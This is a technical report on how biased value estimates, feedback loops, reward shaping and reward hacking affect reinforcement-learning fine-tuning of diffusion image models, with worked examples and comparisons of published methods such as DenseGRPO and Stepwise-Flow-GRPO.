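Q-learning's targets use the highest of several estimates, so they tend to be too high even if every estimate is correct on average. This is called *maximisation bias*. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and each estimate has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 1.54 on average, compared with 0.56 for two actions and 2.51 for a hundred.

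Errors don't have to be random to make the highest estimate too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows this for m actions of equal value whose estimation errors average to zero. If the mean squared error is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), which is 1/3 for ten actions and C = 1.

Bootstrapping compounds this excess because the inflated maximum becomes the target for the values of earlier actions, which then enter other maxima. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt demonstrated the effect with a simulated roulette player who can place any of 170 bets or walk away. A $1 bet loses about 5 cents on average, and walking away is worth $0. After 100,000 updates of every action, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. The learning rate was 1/n at the nth update and the discount was 0.95, so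 an old overestimate shared by all the bets fades only in proportion to n^(−0.05), and continuing to a million updates would remove only about 11% of it.

Van Hasselt's remedy is a *double estimator*, which keeps two sets of estimates trained on separate data. It uses one set to choose the action and the other to estimate that action's value. In the example with ten worthless actions, the second set's errors are independent of the choice, so the chosen action's estimate is 0 on average.

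A double estimator is biased downwards when the actions differ in value. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, again with unit noise. The correct maximum is 1. The higher of two single estimates averages 1.20, while a double estimator averages 0.76 because it chooses the better action 76% of the time. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) shows that this underestimation, combined with approximation error, can create several stable solutions that are not optimal. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) takes the minimum of several estimates for each action, then chooses the action with the highest minimum. The number of estimates controls the bias, which is useful because underestimation is not always better than overestimation.

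Overestimation can harm the policy as well as the estimates, because real errors vary between actions and can change their ranking. The ranking would stay the same only if every value were too high by the same amount. In two Atari games where the deep Q-network's overestimates were extreme, van Hasselt and colleagues found that scores dropped when the overestimation began. Their Double DQN chooses actions with the current network and evaluates them with the target network, which gave more accurate values and more stable learning.

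In Double DQN, the target network is a delayed copy of the current one, so the two share many errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated values in 56 of 57 Atari games. They trained two estimators on different batches of data, with each supplying targets for the other. This reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved performance in 47. The two estimators still shared most of their network. Separating them completely reduced overestimation further, often causing underestimation, but the overall score's gain over Double DQN fell from 31% to 23%.

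The same problem would affect a lagged copy of the policy used as a second predictor in diffusion fine-tuning. If the first predictor is used to choose among candidate denoising steps and the lagged copy is used to score the chosen step, both may overrate the same images. An independently trained predictor would be a better check but would take more compute. Either way, the two predictors would share any errors in the reward function.

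### Extrapolation error

An estimate can also be wrong because the policy has moved to cases that the estimate's training data don't cover. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call this *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They studied offline learning, in which an agent trains on a fixed dataset and cannot try new actions. The value network has to extrapolate to estimate the value of any action missing from the data. If the estimate is too high, the policy shifts toward that action, and bootstrapping carries the error into the estimates for states that the data do cover.

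Researchers trained agents to control a simulated hopping robot on three datasets. Two of these each contained a million steps, one from an agent that had explored widely and the other from an expert. On both, the value estimates became unstable or diverged, and the new agent performed worse than the agent that had collected the data. On the expert data, the new agent quickly learned to choose actions that the expert never took, because the value network overestimated their value.

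The third test isolated the effect of feedback. Two agents trained at the same time on the same data, but only the first agent chose the actions that produced the data. The second agent performed worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's were stable. When the first agent overrated an action, it tried the action and saw the result. The second agent made different mistakes, which nothing in the data tested.

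More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on expert data for a simulated running robot. The agent's actual returns were negative while its value estimates were very large and positive, and adding samples didn't close the gap.

Both papers restrict the policy to actions resembling those in the data. Fujimoto and colleagues use a generative model to propose such actions. Kumar and colleagues let the policy change how often it chooses each action, as long as that action is reasonably likely under the data. They prove an error bound showing that a looser restriction admits worse estimates, while a tighter one may exclude the best policy. The drift penalty plays a similar role in fine-tuning, though it doesn't guarantee that previews are accurate for samples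 that the reference model rarely produces.

Generating new samples during fine-tuning is not enough to correct errors in the value estimate. ReFL generates them at every update but scores only previews, so it doesn't compare an overrated preview with the image the policy would actually have produced.

### Which errors new data correct

In the simplest setting, an agent chooses an action, observes its reward immediately, and updates its estimate. If it overrates an action, it chooses that action often and soon learns the true reward. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, call this *corrective feedback*. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, training a policy to maximise a reward model also produces the examples that the reward model scores inaccurately. Those examples can correct the reward model in a similar way, but only if the developer retrains it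 on them.

Bootstrapping can prevent this correction. *DisCor* illustrates the problem with a small tree of seven states in which rewards appear only at the four leaves. Every run passes through the root but reaches only one leaf, so the root gets more updates than any leaf. The root's targets therefore depend on poorly trained estimates. Because the states share weights, these updates can also spoil estimates that were already correct. In a separate experiment, errors sometimes grew at the states the policy visited more often. The remedy is to give more weight to updates whose targets are likely to be accurate, which tends to train the leaves first.

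Underestimates are harder to correct, because a policy tends to avoid whatever it underrates. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example with no bootstrapping or neural networks. A learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then draws ten more if their average is positive and only one more otherwise. The expected average of all the draws is −0.141, even though every draw is unbiased. An initial average of 1 moves to 1/6 in expectation after ten more draws, while an initial average of −1 moves only to −2/3 after one more.

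The net bias of an adaptive estimate can be negative or positive. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that sampling promising options more often biases their averages downwards, but that reporting only the option with the best average biases the result upwards.

A drift-penalised policy may almost stop sampling an underrated output, though never completely. If the value estimate for one kind of image is 0.5 too low and α is 0.1, a policy that follows the estimate makes that kind of image about 148 (e⁵) times rarer relative to other images. It may not appear at all in a batch of a few hundred samples. The error doesn't necessarily grow, but without those samples there is no new evidence to correct it.

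Some remedies for overestimation make self-reinforcing errors worse. Many robot-control methods train two value networks and use the lower estimate. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) points out that if this estimate peaks at the wrong action, the policy concentrates there and rarely tries the actions that would reveal the mistake. The paper's method trains the policy on the lower estimate but uses an optimistic upper estimate to choose which actions to try. If the upper estimate for an action is wrong, trying that action exposes the error.

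### When a loop settles

*Performative prediction* is the study of predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses repeated retraining, where a developer trains each version of a model on data that the previous version helped to produce. It proves that the models converge if the data depend weakly enough on the model and the loss function is smooth and curved enough around its minimum. Otherwise the models may oscillate or diverge.

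One of their examples has the same form as the loop-gain model. Suppose a feature changes the probability of an outcome by 0.2, and predicting an effect adds 0.2 times the predicted effect. Successive retrained models estimate the effect as 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, eventually settling at 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25. The final estimate is correct because the predictions changed the outcome's probability. The soft value, however, stays fixed during training, so if a loop inflates an estimate of it, all of the inflation is error.

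A feedback loop may settle on a bad solution. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable model is also the one with the highest loss on the data it produces. Stability is therefore weak evidence that a value estimate in fine-tuning is accurate.

### A worked example with a quadratic reward

The following calculation, devised for this report, compares previews from the reference model with previews from the current policy in a case where the correct answer is known.

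Let the reference model's finished sample x_0 be standard normal, and let the noisy sample be y = x_0 + ε, where ε is also standard normal. The reward is r = cx², and α = 1. Since everything is Gaussian, the denoiser's prediction has the form κy, with κ = 1/2 for the reference model.

The target distribution is proportional to exp(−x²/2 + cx²), which is a normal distribution with variance 1/(1 − 2c) as long as c is below 1/2. Its exact denoiser has slope

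κ = 1/(2 − 2c).

The soft value gives the same answer. Because the noise has variance 1, Tweedie's formula implies that the optimal prediction is y/2 + ∇V_soft(y). V_soft(y) is cy²/(4(1 − c)) plus a constant, so its gradient adds c/(2(1 − c)) to the slope of 1/2.

Now replace the soft value with the reward of a preview. A reference preview is y/2, so its reward is cy²/4, with gradient cy/2. Training the policy to match this target gives

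κ = 1/2 + c/2.

A current preview is κy, so its reward is cκ²y², with gradient 2cκ²y. If each round of training fits the resulting target exactly, the slope changes according to

κ ← 1/2 + 2cκ².

| Reward | Exact slope | Reference preview | Current preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.600 | 0.691 |
| c = 0.3 | 0.714 | 0.650 | Grows without limit |
| c = −1 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.309, if each round moves only part of the way |

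**With c = 0.2, feedback increases the error, but the error stays bounded.** The current preview starts from the reference model, so its first update also gives a slope of 0.600. The next two updates give 0.644 and 0.666, and the slope settles at 0.691. The reference preview's slope is 0.025 too low, while the current preview's is 0.066 too high. An exact denoiser with slope κ corresponds to finished samples with variance κ/(1 − κ). The correct variance is 1.67, compared with 1.50 for the reference preview and 2.24 for the current one.

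**With c = 0.3, feedback makes the loop diverge even though a solution exists.** The slope goes from 0.5 to 0.65 and then 0.754, passing the correct value of 0.714. It exceeds 1 at the fifth update, after which no distribution of finished samples corresponds to it, and reaches 44 at the thirteenth. The equation κ = 1/2 + 2cκ² has no solution when c is above 1/4, so the loop diverges for every c between 1/4 and 1/2, although the target distribution exists throughout that range. Smaller steps would delay the divergence but not prevent it.

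**With c = −1, feedback reduces the error.** The reference preview gives a slope of 0, which would make every finished sample identical, although the correct variance is 1/3. The current preview has a stable solution at 0.309, with less than a quarter of the reference preview's error. But full updates never reach it because they alternate between 0 and 0.5. Moving halfway to the target in each round gives 0.25, 0.3125 and then 0.3086, which is close to the solution.

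The difference comes from how the reward gradient changes as the policy moves. When c is positive, the gradient gets larger as predictions move away from zero, so a stronger push in one round leads to an even stronger one in the next. When c is negative, the policy moves predictions towards zero, where the gradient is smaller. The loop gain near a solution is 4cκ, which is 0.55 for c = 0.2 and −1.24 for c = −1.

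The two previews' errors have opposite signs. For small c, the reference slope is too low by about c²/2 and the current slope is too high by about the same amount, so averaging the two gradients removes much of the error. The averaged slopes are 0.629, 0.739 and 0.207 in the three cases. Averaging also makes all three loops converge with full updates, because half of the target no longer depends on the current policy. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) similarly proves that if a fixed share of the data used for retraining doesn't depend on the model, the bound on the loop gain shrinks by that share. But the cancellation of errors is particular to this example.

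The calculation assumes one noise level, Gaussian outputs, a quadratic reward and an exact fit at every y. It has no sampling noise or correction network, and it lets gradients pass through the preview with respect to y. Published methods differ in ways that can change the result. For instance, with the stop-gradient and attenuation that Liu and colleagues use in VGG-Flow, but still without a correction network, the update at the corresponding noise level, t = 1/2, becomes

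κ ← 1/2 + cκ/4.

At c = 0.3 this settles at 0.541. The attenuation prevents runaway growth but leaves a much weaker push than the tilted target requires, although VGG-Flow's objective has a somewhat different optimum. The loop's gain is generally 2ct(1 − t)²/α, so a sharply curved reward or a weak drift penalty could still make it unstable.

### Breaking the loop

The conditions below can occur separately or together, and each remedy has a cost.

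| Condition that can amplify or preserve errors | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The policy being trained also makes the estimate | Freeze the predictor | The fixed preview error remains |
| A stronger push makes the next push stronger | Attenuate the reward gradient or strengthen the drift penalty | Less reward, or a different target |
| The same errors choose an action and evaluate it | Use separately trained estimators | More computation and possible underestimation |
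| The policy moves to samples where the estimate is unreliable | Keep the policy close to the training data | Some better policies become unreachable |
| Training doesn't compare estimates with real outcomes | Score finished outputs from the current policy and use them to correct the estimate | More sampling and noisier targets |
| The policy avoids outputs that it underrates | Keep sampling from the reference model or explore optimistically | Computation spent on outputs that may be poor |

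In the quadratic example, doubling α has the same effect as halving c. With α doubled, the loop at c = 0.3 settles at 0.613, close to the new exact slope of 0.588. A smaller learning rate or a lagged predictor can stop the oscillation at c = −1, but neither can stop the growth at c = 0.3 with the original α, where the update has no stable solution.

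## Raising the predicted value without raising the real one

An error in the value estimate can mislead training even if it never feeds back on itself, because training can raise the predicted value by making the policy produce more of the noisy samples that the estimate overrates. In the two-outcome model with r = −x², for example, a policy that keeps its noisy samples undecided between the two outcomes for longer raises the preview's reward, although every finished sample still earns −1.

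Estimate exploitation raises the predicted value without raising the real one because the estimate is wrong about unfinished outputs. It differs from reward hacking, in which the reward function is wrong about finished outputs. Both make the training curve rise without improving the images, but they need different remedies.

### Reward hacking without a value estimate

Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, studied a case in which only the reward function could be at fault. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT-K, which scores finished images and so has no preview error. The reward was HPSv2, a learned preference score. During training they measured the sharpness of the reward function at the generated images,

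S = r(x) − min r(x + ε) over all changes ε smaller than ρ,

which is the largest drop in reward that a small change to the image can cause. As sharpness rose, the images scored worse on two other preference models. The correlation was −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. Kim and Sim compare this to adversarial examples, in which changes too small for people to notice flip a classifier's answer.

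Many things change together during training, so the correlation alone doesn't show that sharpness causes reward hacking. Better evidence comes from the proposed remedy, which trains on the reward at a nearby image chosen to score badly, x − ρ∇r/‖∇r‖, and perturbs the model's weights in a similar way. On one set of prompts, DRaFT-LV alone raised the HPSv2.1 score from 24.02 to 25.59 but lowered PickScore from 21.02 to 20.96. With the remedy added, both scores rose, to 26.67 and 21.12.

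Flattening the reward would not prevent estimate exploitation. With r = −x², the misleading preview, 0, is already at the flattest point of the reward function. For ρ = 0.1, the sharpness there is only 0.01, compared with 0.21 at the real outcomes, +1 and −1.

### A test with three measurements

A developer can distinguish the two failures by recording three averages at intervals during training:

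- the reward of previews made at a few fixed noise levels
- the terminal reward of outputs completed from the same noisy samples
- an independent measure of quality, such as human ratings or a preference model trained on different data.

| Preview reward | Terminal reward | Independent quality | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | Real improvement |
| Rises | Rises | Flat or falling | Reward hacking |
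| Rises | Flat or falling | Flat or falling | Estimate exploitation |
| Flat | Rises | Rises | Improvement that the estimate misses |

The preview's reward usually differs from the terminal reward before training starts, so the change in the gap matters more than its size. Even a growing gap can be harmless, because if every preview becomes sharper and this raises its reward by the same amount, the estimate still ranks the samples correctly. A more direct check is to draw several possible next steps from one noisy sample, preview each, and then complete each several times. If the steps with the best previews no longer lead to the best finished outputs, training on the previews will reinforce the wrong steps.

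None of the studies in this section reports all three measurements throughout training. Kim and Sim track the target reward and independent scores, but their method has no preview. *DenseGRPO* comes closest. It plots the preview's reward along several sampling runs and finds that this reward stays near the terminal reward and ranks the runs in the same order at every step. But the plot covers only one point in training, and the paper reports independent scores only for the finished models.

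### Rewarding each step for its gain

The risk is greatest for methods that turn previews into a separate reward for each step. DenseGRPO and Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, the method of Savani and colleagues, both do this. Write Φ(x_t) for the reward of the preview made from x_t, with Φ(x_0) = r(x_0) for a finished image. A step from x_t to a less noisy x_s earns the *gain*

g = Φ(x_s) − Φ(x_t).

In DenseGRPO, the current policy generates 24 images for each prompt, each in ten steps with added random noise. Each preview comes from a deterministic run to the end, so the gain measures how much the random step improved the final image compared with a deterministic step. The method compares each gain with those of the other runs at the same step by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

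These gains showed that almost every random step near the end of sampling made the image worse, which suggested that Flow-GRPO's usual sampler was adding too much noise there. DenseGRPO therefore sets the noise for each step before training, raising it slightly where positive and negative gains are about equally common and lowering it elsewhere.

The following results are for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with a separate training run for each reward.

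| Training reward | Before training | Flow-GRPO | DenseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 | 24.64 |
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Accuracy of rendered text | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

These scores are for finished images, so the gains are not just an artefact of the previews. Results on the independent measures are more mixed. Compared with Flow-GRPO, the model trained on PickScore scored higher on aesthetics (6.35 against 5.92) but lower on DeQA, which rates image quality (4.06 against 4.22). The model trained on GenEval also lost image quality, with a DeQA score of 3.83 against 4.01. *DenseGRPO* shows examples of reward hacking and suggests that a more precise signal for each step may make it easier to overfit the reward model. A better value estimate may therefore worsen reward hacking even though it removes the errors that come from the previews.

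With one-step previews, DenseGRPO did worse than Flow-GRPO, which uses no previews. Two-step previews did better, and full deterministic runs did best, even for the same training time. Twenty training steps took 11 GPU-hours with one-step previews, 13 with two-step previews and 19 with full runs. The one-step version may have done worse because the policy exploited errors in the estimate, but inaccurate credit could also have slowed learning without any exploitation. A plot of the preview's reward during that run would help distinguish these explanations.

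Stepwise-Flow-GRPO uses five-step previews and starts every run in a group from the same noise. It normalises the gains from all steps and runs using a single mean and standard deviation. Generating images took about twice as long per training iteration, but the method needed two to three times fewer iterations, so total training time fell by 20% to 40%. It also reached a visibly higher terminal reward in three of four settings.

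In a longer run with GenEval as the reward, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO reached 0.87 after 400 GPU-hours, compared with 0.72 for Flow-GRPO. Since *DenseGRPO* lists Flow-GRPO at 0.95 on the same benchmark, this result shows that the stepwise method learns faster, not that it can reach a higher score. When the reward combined text accuracy with PickScore, Flow-GRPO diverged after about 500 training steps, while Stepwise-Flow-GRPO kept improving.

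Savani and colleagues warn about short previews in their main text, but the comparison in their appendix found little difference between two, five and eight steps. The evidence that short previews do harm therefore comes mainly from DenseGRPO's one-step result.

### Why the sum of the gains is safe

Rewarding progress is an old idea in reinforcement learning, where researchers call it *reward shaping*, and it can go badly wrong. In a well-known example, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal received extra reward for progress and learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on every lap. A full circle would have earned nothing if the agent had lost as much reward for riding away from the goal as it gained for riding back.

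Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a *potential*, and add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. This *potential-based shaping* never changes which policies are best. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other kind of extra reward has this guarantee.

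Generation has a fixed number of steps, so γ can be 1, and the preview's reward can serve as the potential. Adding up the gains from x_t to the end cancels every preview in between and leaves

r(x_0) − Φ(x_t).

The policy reaches x_t before it chooses the next step, so that choice cannot affect Φ(x_t). Subtracting Φ(x_t) therefore changes every option's score by the same amount, and the best next step is the same as under the terminal reward alone. This is true however inaccurate the previews are, and it remains true with a drift penalty.

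Ng and colleagues add the shaping reward to the original one, whereas DenseGRPO and Stepwise-Flow-GRPO replace the terminal reward with the gains. The total is the same because shaping sets the potential of a finished image to zero. The reward for the last step is then r(x_0) − Φ(x_last), where x_last is the sample before the finished image, and this equals the last step's gain.

### How the guarantee fails

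Suppose a noisy sample has a preview worth 0.4, and the policy can take one of two next steps. Option A leads to a preview worth 0.6 but a finished image worth only 0.5. Option B leads to a preview worth 0.3 and a finished image worth 0.9.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from this step | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Gain from the remaining steps | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| Summed gain | +0.1 | +0.5 |

The summed gain correctly favours B, but the step's own gain favours A. If the policy starts by choosing each option half the time and training teaches it to always choose A, the average preview reward rises from 0.45 to 0.6 while the average terminal reward falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The steps after A are penalised for the drop from 0.6 to 0.5, but by then the policy has already chosen A.

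Savani and colleagues argue that maximising the gains is equivalent to maximising the final improvement, because the gains add up to it. This holds for the sum of the gains, but their update credits each step only with its own gain. They also cite a theorem by which such greedy choices come close to the best possible result if, roughly, progress never reduces the reward and each improvement is worth less the later it comes. They did not check whether their reward functions meet these conditions, and option B violates them because its preview gets worse before the image gets better.

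Crediting a step with only its own gain is correct if Φ is the exact value under the current policy. In the example, Φ would then be 0.5 after option A and 0.9 after option B, so the immediate gain would favour B. The later gains would average zero and add only noise. When Φ is wrong, the later gains matter because they correct the error.

Savani and colleagues also tried giving each step a share of later gains, multiplied by 0.95 for every step of delay. For the first of ten steps, this would put 63% of the weight on the terminal reward and the rest on previews. The change did not significantly improve the results. However, the paper numbers its steps downwards from the noisy end, so the printed formula adds the gains of earlier steps instead of later ones. If the code follows the formula, the experiment did not test the intended correction.

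Normalising the gains separately at each step also breaks the cancellation. In the example, if the group contains only A and B, the normalised gains at the current step are +1 for A and −1 for B. If we treat the remaining steps as one, the next gains are −1 for A and +1 for B. Both options then total zero, and the preference for B disappears. Normalising all four gains together gives totals of −0.70 for A and +0.70 for B, which keeps the correct order. Adding up the gains first and then normalising the totals is also safe.

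Normalising DenseGRPO's gains step by step changes how much each step counts, but not which option it favours at a given step, because DenseGRPO never adds up its gains. Gains are usually small near the end, and dividing by their small standard deviation can magnify differences that are mostly noise. Savani and colleagues found that normalising each step separately slowed training but led to a similar final reward.

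A different problem arises because DenseGRPO and Stepwise-Flow-GRPO make their previews with the current policy, so Φ changes after every update. Within one batch, the same version of the policy makes every preview, and the gains still cancel. Across batches, however, the total gain, r(x_0) − Φ(x_1), can rise because the starting preview has become worse. If the finished image's score stays at 0.5 while the starting preview's score falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the total gain rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Both methods treat the scores as constants when they compute an update, so they don't directly train the policy to make the starting preview worse, as a method that passed gradients through both previews would.

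A potential that changes during training also has an advantage when a method credits each step only with its own immediate gain, because that gain is correct only if the previews keep up with the current policy's value. The policy could inflate its own previews, but running the deterministic sampler to the end reduces this risk, because a preview can then score higher only if the finished image does.

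### Other ways to credit the steps

*Know Your Step* (Yue, Ye and colleagues, 2026) rewards each one-step preview directly instead of the gain. Its sampler, designed for very few steps, predicts a clean image, adds fresh noise to it, and predicts again. The method credits the reward of each new prediction to the noisy transition that led to it. In the example, this would also favour option A. But users can stop this sampler after fewer steps, so every prediction is a possible output. Raising the reward of the intermediate predictions is therefore partly the aim, although it can still conflict with the quality of the last one.

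*DenseGRPO* tested the same kind of credit by giving each step the reward of the preview that follows it, instead of the gain in reward. This also outperformed Flow-GRPO, so rewarding previews directly doesn't always lead to exploitation, at least when the previews are good.

*SuperFlow* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assigns credit without using previews. It keeps a running estimate of the average terminal reward for each prompt and subtracts it from the reward of a new image. It normalises the result across the batch, then multiplies it by a factor that depends on the noise at each step. The "step-level advantage" is therefore the same terminal signal at different strengths. If the prompt's average is 0.7, every step toward A's image gets negative credit and every step toward B's gets positive credit.

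A model trained with SuperFlow therefore cannot exploit a preview, but the method also cannot identify a good step in a run that ends badly. SuperFlow improved on Flow-GRPO by 2.8% on GenEval, 16.0% on text rendering and 1.7% on PickScore. It also changes the number of images generated per prompt, so these figures don't show how much the step-level factor contributed.

Another alternative is to score the noisy sample itself. In *DRM*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from most of the layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They added noise to pairs of images for which people had stated a preference, and trained the model to score the preferred image higher. It picked the preferred image 74.0% of the time for clean images, 73.0% at a middle noise level and 65.1% at a high one, compared with 50% for guessing.

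Step-GRPO, the training method, draws several next steps from the same noisy sample, six by default, and compares their scores. This is equivalent to comparing each step's gain, because the starting sample's score is the same for all of them. The reward model is frozen, so training cannot change its score for a given sample. But the policy can still learn to produce samples that the reward model overrates, because later scores never correct the credit given to an earlier step.

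The accuracy figures also come from an easier task, because the test pairs are different images, while the candidates in Step-GRPO differ only by the noise from one step. A separate experiment provides better evidence that the model can rank such candidates. Without any training, the sampler drew six candidates at every step and kept the one with the highest score. ImageReward for the finished images rose from 1.01 to 1.15, and HPSv3 from 8.95 to 9.49.

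Step-GRPO raised HPSv3 to 10.28, compared with 10.07 for ordinary GRPO with the same reward model. ImageReward reached 1.17 instead of 1.14, and PickScore 17.04 instead of 16.95. These results suggest that the policy did not seriously exploit the noisy scores. However, the evaluators are not fully independent of DRM, because Zhang and colleagues trained it partly on preference data from the projects that produced these evaluators (Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and HPDv3).

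The table compares the methods on the three points that can break the guarantee.

| Method | Credit for a step | Sums gains to the end | Normalisation | Estimate changes with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseGRPO | Its own gain | No | Separately at each step | Yes |
| Stepwise-Flow-GRPO | Its own gain | No | All steps together | Yes |
| *Know Your Step* | Reward of the next preview | No | Separately at each step | Yes |
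| DRM with Step-GRPO | Score of the next noisy sample | No | Separately at each step | No |
| SuperFlow | Terminal reward, scaled by step | Not needed | Across the batch, before scaling | No preview |

None of the four methods that score unfinished images meets the conditions for potential-based shaping. Their good results depend on estimates accurate enough to rank the available steps, not on errors canceling out.

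### Does repeating the terminal reward invite shortcuts?

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore or Converge* that the usual alternative, giving every step the same terminal reward, is itself a cause of reward hacking. They write that the model can then find shortcuts that increase the accumulated reward without improving the image.

The mathematics doesn't support this explanation. The gradient of the average terminal reward is

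∇E[r(x_0)] = E[r(x_0) Σ ∇log p_θ(x_s | x_t)],

where the sum runs over the steps. The terminal reward multiplies every term, so repeating it is simply how the formula distributes one reward over the choices that led to it. The policy doesn't collect the reward several times. Even if it did, ten copies of r(x_0) would be highest for the same image as one copy. They could still encourage reward hacking by making the reward ten times stronger relative to the drift penalty, but a larger penalty would cancel that effect.

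A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Repeated rewards give noisy credit to steps that had little effect, and the resulting updates may change the images in ways the reward doesn't measure. The policy would then drift further from the reference model for the same increase in reward.

To test for reward hacking, Yan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods until each resulting model reached an aesthetic score of about 6.0, then compared the images on other measures. The table shows some of the results. FID measures the distance between two sets of images, and lower is better. LPIPS here measures diversity.

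| Method | FID | LPIPS diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO, repeated terminal reward | 95.2 | 0.601 | 0.897 |
| DPOK, repeated terminal reward with a drift penalty | 63.3 | 0.643 | 0.793 |
| DenseReward, different rewards for different steps | 74.3 | 0.548 | 0.723 |
| SGPO, the method of Yan and colleagues | 49.4 | 0.653 | 0.998 |

SGPO did best on all three, but the other rows don't suggest that repetition is the cause. DPOK repeats the terminal reward, yet it had a lower FID and more diversity than DenseReward, which does not repeat it. The drift penalty may matter more than how the method distributes the reward.

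SGPO changes several things at once. It rewards early steps for moving away from the initial noise, gives middle steps the terminal reward plus an exploration bonus, and rewards late steps for keeping the preview close to the original model's image. The late reward acts much like a drift penalty and could account for some of the lower FID. Yan and colleagues tested combinations of the three stages, but none of their tests changed only whether the terminal reward was repeated at every step.

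The exploration bonus also creates a possible shortcut. It multiplies the change in the preview's match to the prompt by the squared distance that the preview moves. Suppose the match improves by 0.1 in one move of length 2, giving a bonus of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The preview then returns to where it started in two moves of length 1, and the match falls by 0.05 each time, reducing the total by 0.05 per move. The total bonus is 0.3 for a round trip, as with the bicycle riding in circles. Yan and colleagues don't report this behaviour, and there are only a few steps in which it could occur, but the bonus lacks the guarantee of a potential-based reward.

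### The case for dense rewards

Dense rewards can help even if repeating the same reward at every step doesn't corrupt training, because a step's gain leaves out most of the noise that the other steps add to the terminal reward. The training speeds of DenseGRPO, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO and Step-GRPO fit this explanation, although DenseGRPO also changes the sampler's noise and Step-GRPO uses a different sampling scheme. In some runs, Flow-GRPO diverged but the stepwise method didn't, which suggests that less noisy credit can make training more stable as well as faster.

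A developer can get part of this benefit without trusting the previews by using the summed gain, r(x_0) − Φ(x_t), where the preview serves only as a baseline. Suppose the terminal rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.2, and previews made halfway through sampling predict three-quarters of their variance. Subtracting the previews then halves the standard deviation to 0.1, the same reduction as averaging four independent runs. If the previews are poor, subtracting them may add noise, but it doesn't favor option A over option B.

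The summed gain still includes the randomness of all the later steps, which a step's own gain leaves out. One compromise is to give later gains partial weight, as in TD(λ), and that weight can change during sampling. A developer could count later gains in full near t = 1, where previews are least reliable, and reduce their weight toward t = 0, where a preview almost matches the finished image and the step's own gain would usually be enough.

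## What ablations of diffusion fine-tuning show

In an ablation, researchers train a method with one component removed or replaced and compare the result with the complete method. Nabla-GFlowNet, VGG-Flow and SQDF all have components that limit the influence of unreliable previews, such as attenuation, correction networks and a discount on early steps. If preview error does much harm in practice, removing these components should make the finished images worse.

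In these ablations, a worse result can mean a lower reward, less variety or more drift from the reference model. The reward is usually a learned aesthetic or preference score of the finished images. To measure variety, researchers generate a batch of images per prompt and calculate how much their features vary in DreamSim, a network trained to judge similarity as people do. To measure drift, they compute the FID between images from the fine-tuned and reference models. The batches are small, so even the untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 has an FID of about 216 on one set of prompts.

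None of these measures tests the value estimate directly, so an ablation detects preview error only through its effect on finished images. Versions also learn at different speeds, which makes it misleading to compare them after the same number of updates. Suppose that after 100 updates one version has a reward of 8 and a diversity of 25, and another has a reward of 7 and a diversity of 28. If the first version also had a diversity of 28 when its reward passed 7, the two make the same trade-off and the first is just faster. A fair comparison plots diversity and drift against reward for many checkpoints.

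### What ReFL and DRaFT lose

The table shows results for the aesthetic score from two papers by Liu and colleagues. The Nabla-GFlowNet experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 200 updates, and the VGG-Flow experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 for 400. All figures are averages over three random seeds.

| Base model | Method | Aesthetic score | Diversity (× 100) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
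| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | No fine-tuning | 5.83 | 35.9 | 216 |
| | DDPO | 6.68 | 33.0 | 312 |
| | ReFL | 9.53 | 8.2 | 1,765 |
| | DRaFT-1 | 10.16 | 4.2 | 1,665 |
| | DRaFT-LV | 10.21 | 6.4 | 1,854 |
| | Nabla-GFlowNet | 7.90 | 29.7 | 317 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | No fine-tuning | 5.99 | 23.1 | 212 |
| | ReFL | 10.00 | 5.6 | 1,338 |
| | DRaFT | 9.54 | 7.8 | 1,518 |
| | Adjoint Matching | 6.87 | 22.3 | 465 |
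| | VGG-Flow | 8.24 | 22.1 | 375 |

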